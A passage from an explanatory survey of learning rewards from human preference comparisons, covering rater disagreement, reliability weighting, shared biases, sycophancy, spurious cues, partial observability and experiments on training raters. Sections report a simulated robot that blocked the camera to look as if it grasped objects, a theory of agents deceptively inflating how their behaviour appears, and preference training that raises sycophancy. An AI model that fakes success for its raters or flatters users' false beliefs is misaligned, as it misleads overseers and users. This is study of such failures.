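B has the highest total. A softmax fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% prefer A. Without clip C, the fitted reward would favour A. The learned order of two behaviours therefore depends on which other behaviours the system showed. Raters also have a reason to lie, because if the 60% who prefer A claimed to prefer C to B, the fitted reward would again favour A.

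Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible rewards for each option instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign to the engineer that hidden context may be affecting the preferences, but it doesn't determine how the agent should respond.

### Whether rewards can be added across people

The average reward, which favours B in the first example, is a possible target for the network, but it is hard to learn because the softmax measures each person's rewards relative to that person's own noise. A gap of 10 means that someone chooses the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. A person with a gap of only 2 and a rationality parameter $\beta$ of 5 would choose it equally often. If the 40 people in the minority were like that, the average reward would favour A by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. We cannot tell from the answers whether these people feel strongly or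 are just careful, and adding the fitted rewards gives careful people more influence.

Economists have long argued about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Lionel Robbins maintained in the 1930s that no observation can show whose satisfaction is greater. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if every person and the group as a whole choose rationally between lotteries, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. His theorem doesn't supply the weights. One could rescale everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but with two clips this turns the sum into a majority vote, and a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

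So a better estimate of the average would not be enough to correct the fitted gap of 0.29. Somebody also has to decide how to combine the raters' interests. Training one network on a pooled database makes that decision by default, without anyone having defended it.

### Giving each rater a reliability

If the raters differ only in how careful they are, the system can learn who deserves more trust. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater $s$ a separate rationality parameter and fit these parameters together with the rewards:

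$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_s(R_A - R_B)}}, \qquad -1 \le \beta_s \le 1$$

Negative values of $\beta_s$ describe raters who tend to choose the worse option. A rater with $\beta_s = -1$ is as informative as a reliable rater once the system has learned to reverse that rater's answers.

The algorithm alternates between the two unknowns. With the rewards held fixed, it computes

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

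where $d_i$ is the reward of the option the rater chose in comparison $i$ minus the reward of the one they rejected. The factor $\kappa_i$ is 1/4 when the current prediction is fifty-fifty and shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and agreed with the current rewards on seven. Starting from $\beta_s = 0$, the first update gives 4/5 = 0.80, and repeated updates approach ln(7/3) = 0.85. For someone who agrees on five of the ten, the differences cancel and $\beta_s$ stays at zero. The algorithm then recomputes the rewards with these reliabilities and starts again.

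Shejole and colleagues tested this on still images and texts with known right answers. In one dataset, 4,091 workers had judged which of two faces was older. The new method put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. When ranking reading passages by difficulty, it reached 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for the plain model and 70.0% for CrowdBT, a reliability method from 2013. The gain on faces is tiny, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs. Reliability estimates helped much more when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce. The plain model's ranking then became much less accurate, while the new method's ranking remained accurate.

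There is a right answer to which of two faces is older, but there may not be one to which of two clips is better. For the 60 raters who prefer A by 3 and the 40 who prefer B by 10, this model fits perfectly with a gap of 10 in favour of A, a reliability of 0.3 for the majority and −1 for the minority. It fits equally well with a gap of 10 in favour of B and reliabilities of −0.3 and 1. Either way, the model treats the disagreement as one group answering backwards, and we can't tell from these answers which group that is. More pairs would help if they involved something both groups want, such as a robot that stays upright. But a single reliability per person cannot represent somebody who agrees with the others about falling and disagrees about speed.

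### A separate reward for each person

Another approach is to model each user separately instead of pooling their comparisons. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) train one reward network per user on comparisons of 25-step clips, then give each user a separate policy. The users are programs that compare a simulated robot's movements by different criteria. Some use only speed, and others combine speed with energy use or height.

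Separate rewards remove the conflict between A and B, but Kim and Choi point out that some users may still end up with a bad robot, because even an accurate reward network can be hard to train a policy on. Their method, CurriPO, uses the differences between users' tastes to avoid this. It keeps every policy it has trained and scores each one with every user's reward network. It then picks the worst-served user among those for whom some existing policy already does tolerably well, and continues training from that policy. For example, a policy trained to run at a moderate speed for one user can become the starting point for a user who wants the robot to sprint.

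Average satisfaction was 0.51 in a test with error-free answers and 12 users who cared only about the speed of a two-legged runner. Ordinary training on each reward network scored 0.34, and the best alternative scored 0.39. With noisy answers, the lead shrank to 0.39 against 0.32. The researchers could average satisfaction across users because they had written the users' utility functions themselves. With real people, that average would be subject to the dispute about adding rewards. Separate policies also don't help when several people have to share one robot.

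### Errors that all lean one way

Disagreement at least leaves traces in the data, such as cycles. A bias that everyone shares may leave none. Suppose that all raters overrate clips in which the robot moves fast, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the undeserved bonuses they give to the two clips. The log-odds of preferring clip A are then

$$(R_A + b_A) - (R_B + b_B)$$

which is exactly what the softmax model predicts for raters whose reward function includes the bonus. If the network can represent the bonus, it fits these answers perfectly and learns the reward and the bias as one quantity.

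Suppose clip B is really better by 1 but the bonus favours A by 2. Raters then choose A 73% of the time. Collecting more answers reduces the standard error of that percentage from 4.4 points after 100 answers to 0.44 points after 10,000, but the estimate still converges on the wrong value. Reliability scores would make matters worse. A rare unbiased rater chooses B 73% of the time, so the method of Shejole and colleagues would assign that person a reliability of −1 and reverse their answers.

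If engineers suspect that a particular feature biases raters, they can give it its own term in the formula and leave that term out of the agent's reward. BARP (2024), a method Shejole and colleagues used for comparison, does this for evaluators who favour items from a certain group. But speed may deserve some reward, and engineers need information beyond the raters' answers to tell how much of their preference for it is a mistake.

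### When agreement becomes part of the reward

A well-studied case in language models is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if raters' preferences fit the softmax, the average reward of answers that agree with the user minus that of answers that correct the user equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement. The reward therefore includes the full strength of any preference for agreement that raters share.

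They also scored 64 answers of each kind per prompt with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts that contained a mistaken belief, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they generated several new answers to each of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates, but it fell on the remaining prompts. Some of the reward gap may come from style, since they used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answers and did not control for length or tone.

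The equality does not hold when no softmax fits the preferences. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example with four text answers, two that agree with the user (*a* and *b*) and two that correct the user (*c* and *d*). The second column gives each pair's weight in the averages.

| Pair | Share of agree-correct pairs | Raters prefer the first | Fitted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over c | 12.5% | 41% | 40% |
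| a over d | 4.2% | 13% | 50% |
| b over c | 62.5% | 36% | 47% |
| b over d | 20.8% | 98% | 58% |

The average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the fitted reward is 0.07 higher for correction. The conflict comes from the comparison of *b* with *d*, where raters choose *b* almost every time (log-odds of 3.9). The softmax can't fit such a large gap in reward between them, because raters also prefer *d* to *c* 94% of the time and *c* to *b* 64% of the time, which completes a cycle.

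The fitted reward favours correction, which matches a plain count of the raters' choices. Weighted by the shares in the table, agreement wins only 48% of these comparisons. The average log-odds favours agreement, so an auditor who used it to predict the direction of the reward would get it wrong.

Shapira and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the prediction can be. If $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the fitted probabilities on agree-correct pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities for those pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

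$$\text{reward gap} \ge \text{average log-odds} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The correction is only 0.125 when the probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and the average error is 0.02. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the correction is nearly 9, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

### Lowering the weight of suspect answers

A single value of $\beta$ for all comparisons can't remove a shared bias, since it rescales the bias together with everything else. Horter and colleagues, who also worked with text, instead give each comparison its own value,

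$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $D$ is the language model's estimate of the probability of bias. The threshold $\theta$ sets where $\beta$ starts to drop, and $k$ sets how sharply. The estimate concerns the answer the person chose, so somebody who avoids a well-known trap keeps a high $\beta$.

This can overturn a majority. Suppose three raters share a bias and a fourth doesn't. The plain softmax fits a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, in favour of the biased option. Starting from equal rewards, each answer pushes the gap towards the rater's choice with strength $\beta/2$, so the fourth rater outweighs the other three if the fourth's $\beta$ is more than three times that of each of the others. With $k = 5$, $\theta = 0.5$ and estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.12 for the three biased raters and 0.88 for the fourth, and the fitted gap becomes 1.4 in favour of the unbiased option.

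The larger of two experiments used 29 kinds of bias, and most of its labels were biased. A model trained with varying $\beta$ gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and only 1.8% when trained with $\beta = 1$ instead. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better.

The result depends on the judging model recognising the bias. Performance improved by over 80 percentage points on all 21 biases that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four it identified less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also needed some known right answers to choose $k$ and $\theta$ and to correct the judge on biases where it tended to pick the wrong side. A judge of robot videos would have to recognise a misleading impression of movement, which may be much harder than spotting a textbook fallacy in writing.

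### Cues that only accompany the right answer

The network can also learn a bias that no rater has if an irrelevant feature always accompanies the one that raters like. For example, if a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes, but the larger cube is red in every clip, the network might learn to reward picking up the red cube.

Hwang and colleagues simulated this situation and swapped the colours for the test. On the picking task, a plain Bradley-Terry reward network ranked 98% of new pairs correctly with the original colours and 54% after the swap. When the network learned from camera images, accuracy after the swap fell to 17%, so it had clearly learned to reward the colour.

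Their remedy asks for a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$, and the reward model converts the clip into a list $\phi$ of the same length. The part of the clip's representation that points in the direction of the reason is

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

The clip's reward is the product of $\phi$ with a third list, which represents the task. The reward therefore splits into a part from $\phi_\parallel$ and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the rater's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainders of the two clips towards equality, so that colour doesn't explain any of the preference.

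After the swap, this version ranked 82% of picking pairs correctly, compared with 60% for a network trained on the same two tasks without reasons. Increasing the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised its accuracy to 91%, while methods without this separation hardly improved. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, its accuracy was 78%.

More varied scenes also help. Training on four tasks together weakened the link with colour, because the larger cube was blue in some of them. With images, joint training alone raised the ordinary network's picking accuracy from 17% to 53%, and adding reasons raised it to 96%. Without images, the network trained without reasons did slightly better than either version with them on one of the four tasks, pulling a cube.

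Unlike the work on sycophancy and cognitive bias, these experiments concern behaviour, but programs supplied both the preferences and the reasons. In the cube tasks, the stated reason was always the true one. People often can't say exactly why they prefer a clip, and a rater who misjudges speed may sincerely give speed as the reason. The method would then increase the mistake's influence on the reward.

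### Raters judge what the video shows

Video clips don't show everything that matters. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks subtract a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a video can't see torque, so a reward that included it would have been a poor stand-in for human preferences. This made their comparison between human and synthetic raters fairer, but on a real robot high torques waste energy and wear out the motors. The reward network receives the robot's actions as input and could represent a torque penalty, but raters' answers contain no information about torque unless the movement also looks jerky. An engineer would have to add the penalty by hand.

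Relevant events can also be visible but hard to interpret. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and a short clip shows only a few hops. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such clips confused their human raters. When a program with access to the score rated clips of the same length, its ratings eventually trained an agent nearly as good as one trained on the score itself. This fits their suspicion, because the program didn't have to work out from the pictures which hops had earned points, but the human raters could also have differed from the program in other ways.

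The agent can also learn to exploit the raters' limited view. OpenAI's 2017 account of the work describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Without such a change, more raters wouldn't have helped, because they would all have seen the same convincing picture. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. If raters believe that 90% of clips that look like a grasp show a real one, they value each of those clips at 9. Suppose also that a real attempt to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time, while covering the object looks like a grasp 95% of the time.

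| Behaviour | Average value to raters | True average return |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 5.4 | 6 |
| Covers the object | 8.55 | 0 |

The agent learns to cover the object. Warning the raters that many grasps are fake doesn't change which behavior scores higher. If they trusted only half of the convincing clips, the two values would fall to 3.0 and 4.75, with covering the object still higher.

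### What can be learned from a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general theory of such cases. Their raters follow the softmax but compare the returns they expect given what they saw, as in the grasping example. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training leads to at least one of two failures. In "deceptive inflation", the agent makes its behaviour look better than it is. In "overjustification", it does worse at the task in order to make a good impression. For instance, a robot might hold every object up to the camera for several seconds because raters doubt any grasp they can't see clearly.

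They also ask what a learner could infer if it had an exact model of what the raters see and believe. Sometimes the raters' answers then determine the return of every possible run, up to a constant. In other cases, no number of answers can remove all the ambiguity. In the grasping example, a learner given the 90% belief can infer only that a convincing clip is worth 9 on average. A real grasp could be worth 10 and a fake one 0, a real one could be worth 11 and a fake one −9, or both could be worth 9, which would make faking as good as grasping.

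The learner's view may also be limited. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that receives only noisy observations. It estimates the hidden state at each step with a slightly wrong model of the environment, then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to these estimates. In their bound on the reward error, the part due to chance in the answers shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the part due to the wrong model does not.

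They show that the error in the estimated situations stays bounded over time if

$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here $\kappa_P$ measures how quickly the influence of past situations fades. It is 1 if the next situation doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if two situations can lead to entirely different successors. $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how much the observations from different situations overlap. If each step adds an error of at most $c$, the total error never exceeds $c/(1-\alpha)$, which is $2c$ for $\alpha = 0.5$.

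This condition is hard for robots to meet. When each movement has a nearly certain outcome, two different positions usually lead to two different next positions, so $\kappa_P$ is close to 0. If $\kappa_P = 0$, $\alpha$ is at least 1 whatever the observations, and the guarantee does not apply. Zolnouri and Cayci present the condition as sufficient, not necessary, so a learner might still succeed with such a robot, but their theorem does not guarantee it.

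## Training raters and rewording the question

Most of the remedies so far adapt the formula or the learning algorithm to the way people answer. An engineer can also keep the formula and try to get people's answers to fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tried this, and the revised version of April 2026 adds two more. Participants first learned the rules and rewards of a game, usually the delivery game with the van and the sheep, so the researchers knew which clip each preference model predicted they would prefer.

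The table shows the percentage of answers that matched those of an error-free rater who follows the target model. Participants could also say that two clips were equally good, so pure guessing would not score 50%. Change in expected return has its own row only in the game with chance, because elsewhere it is equivalent to regret.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
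|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained raters, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained raters, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained raters, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained raters, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
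| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded the question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

### Showing raters the numbers

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return next to the video, another saw its regret under the name "opportunity cost", and a control group saw only the clips. Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers never told participants to use the numbers, but the answers of both groups that saw one moved strongly towards the preference model based on it (p < 0.01).

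The groups judged different mixtures of pairs. In the first round, 39 people saw partial return, 43 saw regret and 42 saw neither (the control group), and almost all the clips they compared were ordinary three-step drives. A second round added 25, 22 and 8 people to these groups, respectively, who judged pairs in which one clip ended early. Such pairs make up 46% of the partial-return data and 41% of the regret data, but only 21% of the control data. They may be easier to predict, because reaching the goal or hitting a sheep matters so much.

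This can't explain the whole effect, though. Even if every answer about the second-round pairs matched the target model in all groups, agreement on the remaining pairs would still have risen from 35% to 54% for partial return and from 44% to 59% for regret.

The display also improved the learned rewards. When the researchers learned a reward function from subsets of the answers, using the displayed model, the influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often than the control answers did. The two did equally well only for partial return with the largest subsets.

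Nobody could use this method in practice, because computing the numbers requires the true reward function, and an engineer who has that doesn't need raters. The experiment shows only that people will readily adopt a criterion they are given, though about a quarter of their answers still departed from it.

### Training raters to apply a model

Training raters requires a known reward function only for the practice material. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 10 people per condition, and each person judged 50 pairs of clips. The three groups judged the same pairs, and both clips in a pair always started on the same square.

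People in the partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far", practised on three clips with feedback, and then judged six pairs without guidance. The researchers then told them to prefer the clip with the higher score and went through an example. Participants judged six more pairs with feedback. After a warning not to favour a van merely because it seemed likely to score well later, they judged a final six pairs, again with feedback. The regret group went through the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. If two clips start on the same square, the one with the higher biggest possible final score has the lower regret.

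Both trained groups moved towards the model they had learned (p < 0.01), by 22 percentage points for partial return and 7 for regret. The partial return group was asked which path had the highest score so far, and the regret group which had the highest possible final score, while the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The effect therefore comes from the training and the wording together.

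The significance tests treat every answer as an independent observation, although each group's answers came from only 10 people. If a person's agreement with a model typically differs from the group average by 10 percentage points, the difference between two groups of 10 has a standard error of 4.5 points. The shift towards partial return would still be clear, but the shift towards regret would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

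Another concern is that training may simply have taught people how the game works. The researchers removed and replaced participants who failed a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep. They removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so learning to calculate regret may well have helped people understand the rules.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that everyone whose answers they kept had passed the test. They add that if one group had merely understood the rewards better, its answers would have fitted both models best, and no group's did. This is convincing for partial-return training, which made answers fit the regret model worse than the control group's did. It is less convincing for regret training, because in their own ranking the regret-trained group's answers fitted both models better than the control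 group's did.

### Why the partial-return answers taught a poor reward

Training raters to use regret also led to better driving when the researchers learned rewards with the regret model. But when they trained raters to use partial return and learned rewards with the partial-return model, the results were comparatively poor, even though the raters' answers fit that model's assumption.

The paper's appendix attributes this to the unknown zero point of the reward scale, which was also the problem in the 2022 experiment. In the first of the new experiments, the researchers deliberately included pairs in which one clip ended early, at the goal or at a sheep, because such pairs help to determine the zero point. This time they generated clips from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a clip that ended early.

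To test the explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached the goal early and the other kept driving, and had a program answer them according to the true partial returns. Learning with partial return then produced near-optimal driving more often for every group and every amount of data, while learning with regret changed little. If the extra answers had helped only because they were error-free, the regret model should have improved too, so the result supports the appendix's explanation. The researchers claim only that the missing pairs explain at least part of the problem.

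With more data, the partial-return model learned good rewards more often from people trained to judge by regret than from people trained to judge by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the model had learned advantages and used them as rewards, but they did not test this. An engineer who plans to use the partial-return model can therefore get worse results by training raters to judge by partial return than by training them to judge by regret.

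### Taking the training to a new game

Training is most useful if raters can learn a model in a game with known rewards and apply it where the rewards are unknown. The researchers therefore trained people in the delivery game, then taught them a space game with different rewards and collected their preferences about that game. In the space game, an ordinary move had a reward of −5, a move through an asteroid field −15, and a gold nugget +3.

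Partial-return training still had an effect in the new game, raising agreement from 60% to 86%. The reported p-value of 0.049 is puzzling, because a rise that large across almost 500 answers per group should give a far smaller p-value. A separate test of how well the model predicted the answers gave p < 0.01. Regret training had no detectable effect in the new game (p = 0.94).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame mental fatigue. People in the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. They also rated their own ability to judge the quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0.

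However, a score of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and there are other possible reasons. Adding up a score works the same way in any game, whereas judging regret requires knowing the best routes in the new game. There was also little room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, almost as often as the people who had trained and answered in the delivery game.

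### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is much cheaper. Participants took about half as long without training in a preference model, and the researchers halved the payment from $7.50 to $3.75. Nine people per condition answered one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

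The authors chose the last two by ranked-choice voting among themselves, so better wordings may exist. One option they rejected was to ask which path an expert would be more likely to take.

The question about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by 10 points (p = 0.016). The question about decision-making did not detectably change agreement with regret (p = 0.71). Learning from either group's preferences with the matching model led to near-optimal driving more often than learning from the control group's. For regret, this may be due to which nine people were in the group, since their answers did not fit the model detectably better. The researchers had removed 33 of 60 participants for poor understanding or inattention, so the results come from people who understood the game well.

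Raters asked about immediate outcomes still considered what might happen after the clip. In all three groups, the change in state value during a clip influenced the answers.

The last experiment added chance to the delivery game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, possibly on top of a sheep, so a good decision can end badly. The researchers worded one question to favour the regret model and another to favour the model based on the change in expected return, but neither made answers fit the intended model significantly better. The second question instead made answers fit the regret model better (p < 0.01). Engineers who reword a question therefore need to check its effect on raters whose rewards are known.

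### What raters do without training

In the control groups for training and rewording with certain outcomes, 69% to 73% of answers agreed with regret and 54% to 60% with partial return. This fits the 2022 data from the delivery game. It is more notable because the control group for the training experiment had watched a running "score so far" while learning to drive, and nobody had mentioned future scores to them.

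These groups can't show whether people judge by regret in full, because both clips in each pair started on the same square and the value of the starting position cancelled out. A rater who ignored that value and added the prospects at the end to the rewards in the clip would give the same answers. In the game with chance, the control group agreed about equally often with regret (66%) and with the change in expected return (68%), so it remains unclear whether people disregard luck.

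Raters already lean towards judging clips by regret, so they have to suppress a habit when trained to use partial return, but not when trained to use regret. Partial-return training also discards information when rewards are rare, as in chess.

### The instructions of 2017

Christiano and colleagues had already steered their raters towards partial return, though they did not test the effect. They told raters to judge only events in the clip. If an Atari player was already dead when the clip began, raters were told to treat it as average play, which keeps the starting situation out of the judgement.

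Some instructions also specified how to combine moments. For a robot arm reaching for a target, raters were told that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose the distances are 0 and 2 in one clip and 1 and 1 in the other. The distances add up to 2 in both clips, but their squares add up to 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so using squared distances makes the first clip worse, as the instruction requires. The wording therefore influenced the reward that the network should learn for each moment.

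The clearest sign that instructions matter comes from Ant, the four-legged robot for which human answers worked better than synthetic ones. Raters had to favour the robot that was standing upright or, failing that, the one whose centre was higher. Speed to the right was a tiebreaker. Christiano and colleagues tentatively credit this instruction for the advantage, but they had no comparison group of raters who worked without it.

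The Ant instruction told people what to value, unlike the training in the delivery game. The instruction helped because the researchers already knew that a robot has to stand before it can walk well.

### Whether training changes what people express

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people use a reward function to choose between clips, not the reward function itself. The two are easy to keep separate in their experiments, because the researchers supplied the rewards and participants had no goals of their own that training could change. But a rater who has to say whether a backflip is elegant uses a personal standard, and nobody can check whether the training has changed it.

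After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so people in the partial-return group often gave answers that followed the rule but not their own view. This is acceptable if the learning algorithm interprets the answers by the same rule, since the reward function behind them may be unchanged, but it becomes a problem if someone later reads the answers as plain statements of what people wanted.

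Instructions can also replace raters' preferences with those of whoever wrote the instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites the team behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. The team wrote the labelling instructions and counted it against applicants for the labelling work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

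The distinction between a preference and its expression also assumes that people have a settled preference before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct one on the spot from the context of the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on language models, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Such judgements about values probably depend more on wording than judgements about which robot moved farther do. But if the wording partly creates the preference, a neutral question doesn't reveal a truer one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly accept this, concluding that feedback reflects both people's underlying preferences and the interface that collects it.

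The claim that training changes only how people express their preferences could be tested on people with goals of their own. Researchers could train one group to judge clips by partial return and another by regret, then learn a reward function from each group's answers with the matching model. The clips would need to include enough early endings to fix the zero point. If the claim is right, the two reward functions should lead to much the same behaviour.
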